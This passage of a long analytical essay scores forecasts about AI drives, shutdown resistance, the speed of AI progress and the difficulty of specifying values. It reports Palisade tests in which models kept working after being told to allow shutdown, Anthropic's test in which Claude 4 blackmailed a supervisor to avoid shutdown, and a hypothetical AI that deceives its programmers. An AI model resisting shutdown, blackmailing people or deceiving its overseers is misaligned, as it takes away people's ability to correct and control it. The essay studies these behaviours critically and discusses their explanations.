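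They also suggested reading the paper as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers could then explain how their own system differs from the model. On this reading, the paper makes no forecast about real machines. But Omohundro said in the talk that he was describing almost every sufficiently powerful system, which is hard to reconcile with this reading.

Later writers have tried to supply the missing steps with mathematics, and Thorstad examines two of these attempts. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or prevent anyone from pressing it. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably stop anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results and is indifferent to whether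 it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would end badly, and that an agent that cares about human wishes isn't indifferent to ignoring them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found but drops it when asked.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár used a counting argument to limit the chance that a trained system accepts shutdown. They assumed that the system is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have produced the best behaviour in training. (A reward function scores situations, much as a utility function does.) Each one that favours shutting down in a new situation has a counterpart that favours staying on, made by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to. The chance that the system accepts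 shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls as the number of such states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current AI systems generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if its training included no albino snakes.

Neither result establishes the strong claim as Omohundro stated it. Both replace his assumptions about self-improvement with others that are at least explicit enough to argue about.

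### Models that kept working

Researchers began to test language models for this kind of behaviour only in the 2020s. According to the literature review in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals on questionnaires. Models also expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. These were only stated preferences, but they suggest that ordinary training doesn't automatically counteract the drives.

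In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The most cited tests come from Palisade Research, which first reported them in 2025. Thorstad calls the version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, the most comprehensive assessment so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to request the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The task was as harmless as chess, and nobody had instructed the models to protect themselves.

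| What Palisade told the models | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| Only that the next request would shut them down | GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 each resisted in 88% to 95% of runs |
| Also to comply with the shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Also to comply even if it interfered with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Also that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" | Grok 4 2% |

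Thorstad describes these three models as the most capable of the thirteen. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a higher figure for such tests, up to 97 per cent resistance despite explicit instructions not to interfere. That figure may be for a different wording or placement of the instruction.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) uses the Palisade results to show that the problem isn't confined to one company's models. It adds that Palisade repeated the test with a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance. But it argues that the differences between companies point to specific training choices rather than something inherent in language models. That would make it harder to credit Omohundro, who predicted the drives in systems "of any design".

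### Unclear instructions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 post by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, offered the main rival explanation within months. The researchers re-examined Palisade's set-up, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told the model clearly that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

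Thorstad reports that the researchers also changed the instructions for three leading models in two other ways, each of which eliminated the resistance completely. One change told the models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep requesting problems. The other told them why they were being shut down, which was that the researchers were going to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model with a survival instinct should have resisted more after hearing this. Omohundro's robot would have less reason to resist, provided that the successor would do the same work, so this result counts against a survival instinct but not against his argument.

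In the comments under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader suggested that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but don't find this compelling enough to override explicit instructions. Another distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. This second reader thought the narrow kind and instruction-following could explain all the results, but didn't rule out the general kind.

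Palisade has replied that it never claimed a survival motive and that it also attributes the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks. It added that its strongest wording had not eliminated resistance, which matches the 2 per cent for Grok 4.

The two teams therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. Google DeepMind describes the behavior as a misguided attempt to finish a task, which is very close to what Omohundro described. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized his argument with a chess robot that should avoid being turned off because "being turned off means that you play no chess". He wrote this nine years before the tests, so he didn't reinterpret his argument to fit them. The DeepMind result refutes the claim that the models were afraid to die, which Omohundro didn't make. But he also expected the drive to be strong enough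 that people couldn't just unplug the robot, and in these tests a sentence or two was usually enough to overcome it.

The ambiguity explanation fits Anthropic's blackmail test less easily. A later post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, acknowledges that some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, and that explicit safety warnings did not eliminate it. The post also reports that in simple scenarios models always complied with shutdown when their instructions contained no conflicting goals, which supports the explanation for those cases. Anthropic's test, set in a fictional company, was more complicated, and its story made blackmail an obvious next move, so the model could also have been continuing the plot.

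Two studies from 2026 tried to test for self-preservation without giving the model an unfinished task. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which Migliarini and colleagues asked models to decide whether a company should replace one piece of software with another. The model sometimes played the software in use and sometimes the proposed replacement. If it invented switching costs in the first role and dismissed the same costs in the second, the researchers inferred a bias towards self-preservation. Unclear instructions about finishing a task can't easily explain this inconsistency. But the model might be imitating the way people defend their own jobs, and Omohundro's argument predicts the inconsistency only if staying in use serves some further goal.

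According to the same literature review that covers Perez, Potter and colleagues studied cases in which models acted to preserve *another* model. Omohundro's argument doesn't cover this, except where the other model is useful for the first one's goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tests whether adjusting a very small model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown without disturbing its other answers. The model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, and the paper warns that choosing "keep" doesn't show that the model has any aim of preserving itself.

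### Do current models meet the condition?

The answer depends on what "sufficiently advanced" meant in 2008. Read loosely, the phrase covers any system that pursues a goal and can foresee what would happen if someone switched it off. This reading has some support. The definition in Omohundro's talk requires only a goal and well-chosen actions, and his argument for self-protection doesn't depend on self-improvement. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post from before the experiments, took him to mean AIs "of the kind we already have". It objected that a program's goals mean nothing outside its search space, the set of possibilities it was built to consider.

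On a strict reading, the claim covers only systems that have improved themselves until they approximate expected-utility maximisers. Omohundro told his audience that sufficiently powerful systems would "through the process of learning and self-improvement, converge on a particular architecture". He included the systems discussed at the conference, but the most natural reading is that he meant what they would become. The strict reading deserves a weight of about 0.7 and the loose one 0.3, because the strict reading fits more of the text.

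Palisade's models met the condition on the loose reading, because they had a task, knew that a shutdown was coming and could act on that knowledge. They didn't meet it on the strict reading, since none of them had rewritten itself or its goals. They also didn't behave like the chess robot in the arithmetic above, which would have kept guarding its switch after a polite request. A defender could say that the models' real goal was to follow instructions, so clearer instructions changed what the goal required. That answer illustrates why Armstrong and colleagues thought it uninformative to call something a utility maximiser.

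### If the tests had come out the other way

If all thirteen models had shut down every time, Omohundro's admirers could reasonably have replied that the models weren't advanced enough, that their makers had trained them to obey, or that a few maths problems weren't worth resisting for. Anyone who would have used one of these replies to protect the strong claim can't count the actual result as a success for it. Much of this isn't hypothetical, because Thorstad reports high resistance for only three of the thirteen models and sees the results for most of them as evidence against widespread resistance.

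If the models had gone on resisting after every clarification, the ambiguity explanation would have failed. Its supporters therefore risked being proved wrong, but the explanation held up for the three models they tested. Other sceptics could still have said that the models were imitating stories about rebellious robots. Thorstad's objections, that Palisade ran only one kind of task and that resistance in it did no significant harm, would have applied whatever the result. He was objecting to the claim that AI will resist shutdown when resisting would cause an existential catastrophe, which is a much bigger claim than the one about the chess robot.

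The weak claim is borne out. AI systems with a harmless task have resisted shutdown although nobody programmed them to, apparently for the reason Omohundro gave. How much credit he deserves depends on the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues thought the weak claim nearly certain by 2014, but his argument had already persuaded them. Others were not persuaded. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour, and Omohundro recalls members of his early audiences shouting at him. Yet even a firm sceptic might have expected some program to ignore an order to stop. A baseline of 0.6 would make the likelihood ratio at most about 1.7, which is modest credit.

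On the loose reading, the shutdown tests contradict the strong claim, since most of the models mostly complied and the others usually did so when given a clear instruction. One could defend the claim only by counting ordinary training and a sentence in the prompt as "explicitly counteracting" the drive, which would make it nearly impossible to refute. On the strict reading, which has more support in the text, the claim is not yet testable. The agent incidents of summer 2026, covered in a later section, involved more capable systems in less artificial settings, but an AI that has rebuilt itself into an expected-utility maximiser would be a different kind of system from those too.

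## Hanson and Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress, 2008

In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about what would happen once an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but thought that many projects and the wider economy would share in it. Yudkowsky has since claimed that events supported his view, and others have claimed that they supported Hanson's.

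Anyone scoring Dreyfus or Omohundro has to guess what an informed opponent would have expected. Here the opponent wrote his expectations down.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in a free e-book published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. It also contains a transcript of a live debate, which LessWrong's page of the same title dates to June 2011, and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. People often quote all of this as "the 2008 debate", but by 2011 both men had seen three more years of AI research, and Hanson was already citing the victory of IBM's program Watson on *Jeopardy!* as evidence for his side.

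### The argument about tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly enter most industries and, in effect, "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that spent years doing so. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Then it lost most of its funding and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough to make most tools effective. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He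 asked why a small team of AIs should be any different.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that improves its own design gets better at improving it, so the gains compound. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. He also expected the gains to stay within one project, because AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another.

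Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. For example, the lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if rivals can copy one another or use the same standards. Yudkowsky accepted every factor after Hanson reworded a sentence, and added some of his own. They disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI. Hanson wrote that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

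### Where they differed

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared some expectations that many of their contemporaries would have rejected. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, though neither was confident about the date, and both expected an economy with it to grow far faster than today's. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

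Expectations that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared can't show which of them was the better forecaster. Suppose both gave a 0.8 probability to AI becoming a major technology by 2026, and a sceptic gave it 0.4. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 2 for each of them against the sceptic, but 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 between them. The researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2021, arguing that if two people predict the same near future, neither should later say "see how much the world looked like I said".

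Checking how each man understood the other helps identify their real differences. Hanson summarised the rival view as the fear that a small team of AI minds, or even one, would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. That is close to what Yudkowsky wrote. But when Hanson suggested growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky objected that this "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end. He expected an AI to take "some number of years" to reach a critical point, and to explode only after that. Years of steady progress before the critical point would therefore not contradict his forecast.

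Yudkowsky described Hanson as expecting AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to "undergo a collective FOOM of self-improvement", although people now tend to remember Hanson as the one who expected AI to be slow. Their main dispute was therefore about concentration. If Hanson was right, no single AI could achieve this self-improvement alone.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed comparison of their records. It goes through the book and quotes both men with page numbers, and the table below draws mainly on those quotations. In the table, Cyc is a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and an emulation is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs as a program.

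| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Who grows once AI can improve itself? | One project, far ahead of everyone else | Many projects and the economy, together |
| Will AI designs become more alike? | He saw no reason to assume so | Yes, as happens with almost every new technology |
| Can AIs share what they have learned? | With difficulty, even if they have the same design | More easily as designs converge |
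| Is Cyc useful? | Hardly at all | Yes, and serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge |
| Will AI need accumulated human knowledge? | The right design could do without most of it | Yes, a great deal of it |
| How much computing power will AI need? | A 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | A vast amount |
| Which will come first, AI or emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin |

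Most of these statements date from 2008, but the quotations for Yudkowsky's view of human knowledge and Hanson's view of computing power are from 2011.

The most quoted line of the debate is also from 2011, when Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He meant a small team that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself.

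### Later claims of victory

The early claims were about the board game Go. In 2016, when the program AlphaGo was beating professional players, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this confirmed what he had said in the debate. A year later AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without studying any human games, and he argued that it played better because it had discarded centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always been consistent with narrow tools improving quickly without accumulated knowledge.

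In the 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote, "I claim that I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". He said that AlphaGo was a surprise on views like Hanson's, and that defenders of those views could always "go back afterwards and claim it wasn't really a surprise". He was accusing them of hindsight bias, which is a fair worry.

Yudkowsky's memory of the debate may have suffered in the same way. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so a general system should be able to handle many subjects. He thought that GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks with a fairly simple design, had proved him right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find the argument. He may have made it elsewhere,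 or in comments that the book left out. The book does contain his 2011 claim that an AI able to replace a human biologist would also be able to learn many other jobs. But that claim is about breadth, and it could be true of an AI with a very complicated design.

Yudkowsky has also written that capabilities "started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement", which he called a surprise, and that in the 2010s AI generalised faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. These concessions count against his own position and deserve more weight than his claim of victory.

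Hanson restated his position in 2023. As quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He added that recent chatbots are especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people worry about. This is close to what he wrote in 2008, so he isn't reinterpreting his old posts to fit new events.

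Yudkowsky's main public demand in 2023 was for international law to restrict large clusters of the chips that train AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats this as a sign that he had changed his mind about computing power, since a ban would push researchers to look for better algorithms instead. The inference is weak, because someone who still believed that algorithms matter most in the long run could want to ban the method that was working at the time. His 2025 book, covered in a later section, continued the campaign.

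### How Garfinkel chose his examples

The best-known attack on Yudkowsky's record came from the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. In June 2022 Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk more weight than those of other thoughtful people who had studied the subject for years. He offered these examples:

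- In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and argued that it would probably destroy humanity.
- In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the debate with Hanson, he expected progress to be sudden, confined to one project and cheap in computing power.
- He treated his early arguments about AI risk as close to decisive when they had large gaps.
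- He relied too much on arguments from the theorem about expected-utility maximisers, which Omohundro also used.

Garfinkel thought the 1999 and 2001 forecasts were fairly clear failures and the other examples more disputable. He argued that the importance of computing power and data in recent AI fits Hanson's side of the debate better, and that the arguments for a sudden jump were too weak to justify such an extreme forecast. He conceded that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and that some of Yudkowsky's other views were more reasonable. He also said that he was working from old notes and hadn't read the debate for several years. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that he mostly didn't want to defend the view that Hanson had performed well.

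The writer Gwern Branwen replied that he was amazed anyone could think deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had vindicated Hanson. He argued that the field had ended up with very simple general designs, a few dozen lines of code long, that took over one specialised area after another. He thought this matched Yudkowsky's picture of the years before an intelligence explosion, and said that Hanson had instead recommended small models built by experts for each problem. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had overrated the need for many separate modules, but still held to his point about computing power and data.

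Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a balanced survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. That is a reasonable defence of the post as a corrective, but a cherry-picked list is weak evidence of how good a forecaster someone is.

Suppose one author made fifty forecasts and got five wrong, while another made ten and got five wrong. A critic who looks only for failures can find five from each author, so the two lists look equally bad. If the critic instead drew five forecasts at random from each author, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 1 in 2.1 million for the first author and 1 in 252 for the second. Drawing five failures would then be strong evidence that the forecasts came from the second author.

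Searching for failures also penalises people who write a lot. Ngo complained that Garfinkel's method favours people who are quieter and make fewer useful claims, and said that in a new field a mixed track record is "the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that originality and calibration are different skills, and that his post was only about calibration, meaning whether someone's probabilities match how often things happen.

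Another commenter objected that the clearest failures were more than twenty years old and that Yudkowsky had explicitly disavowed them. Garfinkel had already mentioned in the post that Yudkowsky disowned his work from before 2003, but said that Yudkowsky's account of his early mistakes was about how long he took to see the danger of AI and didn't address his forecasting errors.

A disavowal doesn't change what the old text committed its author to, so the nanotechnology forecast is still contradicted, but it does change what the failure implies about the author's later writing. A disavowal published before the deadline shows that the author was updating before the outcome was known, and the scorer should treat it as a new text. One published afterwards shows much less. In either case, a forecast someone made at twenty is weak evidence about how reliable their forecasts are at forty.

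People can also change their standards of evidence depending on the conclusion. An earlier critic of Yudkowsky argued that only numerical forecasts, like those on forecasting websites, should count as a track record, but then shared Garfinkel's post. A commenter pointed out that Garfinkel's evidence was just as qualitative as the successes the critic had refused to count.

An unselected sample would start from a complete list of what an author published in a fixed period, including minor posts and retractions. The scorer would assess all of it or a random draw, extracting the claims before looking at what happened, and then do the same for other authors. Comparing authors is hard because many of them wrote little about AI, and someone who made no forecasts can't have made wrong ones. One remedy is to look for answers to the same questions in every author's writings and report how often there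 are none. The questions need to be chosen by a rule, such as taking them from surveys of the time, because a list of famous events would favour whichever author those events made famous.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* avoids part of the problem by scoring a single document. It still covers only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023, and its author skimmed passages that seemed irrelevant. The choice of debate wasn't random either, because readers went back to it after AI had become important. The post gives Hanson a slight lead, though by its own account other weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

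### The verdicts in October 2026

The verdict on the main dispute is *not yet testable* for both men. AI systems now help to write the software that trains their successors, but people still direct the work, and no system has rebuilt itself and moved far ahead of all the others. Several companies have systems of similar ability, which looks more like what Hanson expected, but Yudkowsky had allowed for years of progress before the critical point. Hanson's collective boom hasn't happened either, since the world economy is not doubling every few months.

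The 2011 picture of an AI built in a basement is wrong as a description of how AI would reach its present level. The most capable systems have come from large companies with enormous data centres, and they affected the world long before any intelligence explosion.

Hanson was right that AI designs would be similar. The leading systems are nearly all neural networks, and most use one design, the transformer, so engineers can use an improvement made for text in image or speech systems too. Yudkowsky had written that self-improvements would "definitely stay put" if projects still had completely incompatible designs at the time of the takeoff. This claim can't be scored because its condition now looks unlikely to be met, but he was wrong to expect the diversity of 2008 to last.

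Whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about AIs sharing what they have learned depends on what counts as sharing. Engineers can average the internal numbers of two models and get a working combination, but generally only if both began as copies of the same partly trained model. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore gave this point to Yudkowsky, and one added that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. But a model can learn a great deal by training on another model's answers. I think Yudkowsky was right about direct exchange and Hanson was right about this indirect kind.

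Events have contradicted Hanson's forecast about Cyc. He wrote that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Today's systems do depend on knowing a lot, so his condition is met, but their makers got the knowledge from ordinary text instead. In the comments under his post, Hanson wrote that AIs able to use Cyc "should be feasible well before" AIs able to use random human writings. A commenter wouldn't take that for granted, and AIs able to use human writings came first.

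**Human knowledge.** Hanson's broader claim has done much better so far. The most general AI systems learned from a large share of everything people have written, and even DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games. But a future system might learn without human knowledge, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

**Computing power.** Yudkowsky's estimate that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind is a claim about what is possible, and nobody has refuted it. But he also expected algorithms to matter more than hardware, which doesn't fit what happened. The modern boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network too large to train without graphics chips. The computing power used for the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

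Yudkowsky argues in his defence that researchers needed so much computing power because they weren't clever enough to do without it. One commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from modern chips or from a modern paper explaining the transformer, and thought they would have gained more from the paper. No one can check this, so the defence can't show that a forecast about what researchers would actually do was correct.

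AI is now far ahead of brain emulation. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because Hanson had thought emulations only a little more likely than AI to come first.

I have left out their dispute over how many insights AI would need, because neither forecast can be scored without a rule for counting insights. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected about ten, possibly only one or two of them important, while Hanson expected a great many small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, but a commenter expected that a later system would match it with no more than two new ideas.

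Rough numbers from Kent's chart show how close the result is. They are estimates of what each man's words implied, and other estimates would also be reasonable.

| What had happened by October 2026 | Probability implied by Yudkowsky | Probability implied by Hanson | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs converged | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5 for Hanson |
| The most general systems relied on vast human knowledge | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5 for Hanson |
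| Leading systems needed vast computing power | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5 for Hanson |
| Serious projects did not import Cyc | 0.93 | 0.25 | 3.7 for Yudkowsky |
| AI came before emulations | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.7 for Yudkowsky |

Multiplying all five rows gives a ratio of about 2.5 in Hanson's favour. Without the rows on human knowledge and computing power, for which one man's statement dates from 2011, the ratio is about 2.5 in Yudkowsky's favour. Adding a row for simple general methods, as Branwen would want, would help Yudkowsky further. Who comes out ahead therefore depends mostly on which claims are included. The rows also overlap, so multiplying them exaggerates the evidence.

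These side issues bear on the main dispute because both men accepted the same list of factors that affect a leader's advantage. They agreed that shared designs and easy copying reduce it, so the convergence of AI designs should make a runaway project less likely even by Yudkowsky's reasoning. But they also agreed that unequal resources increase it, and only a few companies can now afford to train the largest systems.

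## What Yudkowsky and MIRI wrote about human values, 2007 to 2017

In the years when Yudkowsky was debating Hanson about how quickly a machine might improve itself, he was also arguing about what such a machine would want. His colleagues at MIRI (the Singularity Institute until 2013) developed the argument further. They thought that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm, and that human values are too complicated for anyone to state the right goal easily. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people have disagreed about whether its good sense proves Yudkowsky and MIRI wrong. Much of that disagreement is about what they had claimed, and their writing from before 2018 is the best evidence of that.

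Readers have found three different claims in those writings:

- **Comprehension:** an AI would not understand human values.
- **Specification:** people could not put human values into a form that a machine could use as its goal.
- **Motivation:** an AI that understood human values would still not be moved by them.

A person can have any one of these without the others. A burglar may know how much his victim loves her grandmother's ring and take it anyway. Most people can recognize a good joke, but hardly anyone could write down a rule for doing so.

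All three claims are conditional on someone building a very capable AI. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that he could worry about superintelligence without expecting it soon.

### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, it could reset time after 99 per cent of a coin's heads and 1 per cent of its tails. Out of 1,000 flips, 5 of the 500 heads and 495 of the 500 tails would not be reset, so the user would see tails 99 times as often as heads.

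The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

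The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each correction rules out only a disaster that someone has already thought of. With enough corrections, the wish would become a list of the user's judgments of every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compared this to teaching a computer addition by entering one sum at a time.

A human rescuer needs no such list because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky argued that people leave most of their values out of a request because the listener shares them. Those values also involve difficult trade-offs. Most people would accept the death of the family dog to save the mother, but it is less clear whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. He measured the difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length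 of the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's judgements. That length is finite, he wrote, but this "does not make it small", and he concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

This is an argument for the specification claim, because the pump is not intelligent and so can't understand or misunderstand anything. Yudkowsky went on to discuss more intelligent genies, which he thought would be more dangerous because they would find solutions that people couldn't imagine, just as a chimpanzee wouldn't think of a nuclear weapon. That view counts against reading the pump as a picture of an AI without common sense, since greater intelligence should reduce a problem caused by poor understanding.

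### A goal that works until the machine gets smarter

The 2007 essay doesn't mention AI by name. Yudkowsky made the connection in a 2011 paper on complex value systems, where he used the burning building again and traced the problem to the agent's utility function. He was answering people who thought a simple goal would be enough, and he argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the result. In one of his examples, a machine with every human value except boredom, the wish for variety, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated endlessly.

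In the paper's abstract he called the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". So by 2011 he was already proposing that machines learn human values, at least in part, instead of having programmers write them all down.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an undated page on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for before 2018, gives the thesis a more exact form. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty and friendship, and claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code. This claim is modest because it sets only a minimum length. A program of ten million lines that captured human values would be consistent with it.

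Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on why aligning AI is hard includes a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it seems to work well. When the programmers make it smarter, it asks whether it can inject people with heroin, so they add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it sees that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. It also sees that the programmers would change its goal if they noticed, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

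This AI talks to its programmers in English and predicts what they would object to, so it understands human wishes quite well. This understanding is part of what makes it dangerous.

The story also shows why a goal that is nearly always right might not be good enough. Suppose a rule scores a million possible plans, all correctly except for ten terrible ones that it puts at the top. Someone who picks at random from the plans the rule approves will very probably avoid those ten, but a machine that looks for the highest score will pick one of them every time. A rule could therefore be about as reliable as a sensible person and still be a dangerous goal for a powerful machine.

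Yudkowsky didn't specify in either text how accurate the rule must be. The 2007 essay somewhat supports a human standard, because the wish has to capture "all the judgments you would make". The 2016 story suggests a stricter standard, since the rule has to work even when a machine searches for its mistakes.

### Teaching values by example

In January 2015, MIRI released *The Value Learning Problem*, a report by its researcher Nate Soares (MIRI, 2015). Soares warned in the abstract that a superintelligent machine wouldn't do what people intended just because they intended it, and that "it will act as programmed". He imagined a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Its makers presumably didn't want this, but he wrote that a system smart enough to work out their intentions "is not compelled to act accordingly". He compared it to people who learn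 that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Soares discussed training a machine on examples that people had labelled as good or bad. One difficulty he described is that a machine's model of the world changes as it learns. In his example, programmers give a machine the goal of making diamonds by finding the carbon atoms in its model and tying the goal to them. Later the machine learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, with no separate item for carbon atoms. The machine now understands diamonds better, but its goal may no longer refer to anything.

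The same thing could happen with a goal based on what people want. Soares considered letting the machine build a model of its human operator and then extracting the operator's preferences from that model. This "would be no easy task", he wrote, partly because the machine might come to see the operator as a fuzzy, changing arrangement of cells and atoms. The phrase refers to the difficulty of finding the part of the machine's model that represents a person's preferences and keeping the goal attached to it as the model changes. Out of context, it could be mistaken for a forecast that machines would struggle to learn what people want.

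MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, also addresses human values, in a section called "Value Specification". In the 2017 version they called writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They suggested that a system might instead learn human intentions in much the way that systems learn from examples to recognise cats in pictures, which nobody can write a rule to do. They also warned that a system able to work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them.

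In a talk the same year, Soares discussed the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. He imagined the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and chooses whatever action gives it the highest expected score.

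The program has two faults. Its score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and it never has a reason to stop. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99 per cent sure, and the score has no penalty for the extra water. A broom that spoke perfect English would behave the same way if it had this score.

Soares thought the critical work was mostly "in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the machine that chooses actions. The better the learning process, he said, the less precisely people would have to state what they value. He therefore thought people might fail to produce the right goal, or might produce it and fail to make the machine pursue it.

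### Loosemore's objection and Bensinger's answer

The comprehension reading is older than GPT-4. In 2012 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore published an article about what he called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. He discussed an example in which people tell a computer to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore objected that a machine that couldn't see that nobody meant this would also misunderstand too much else about the world to become powerful.

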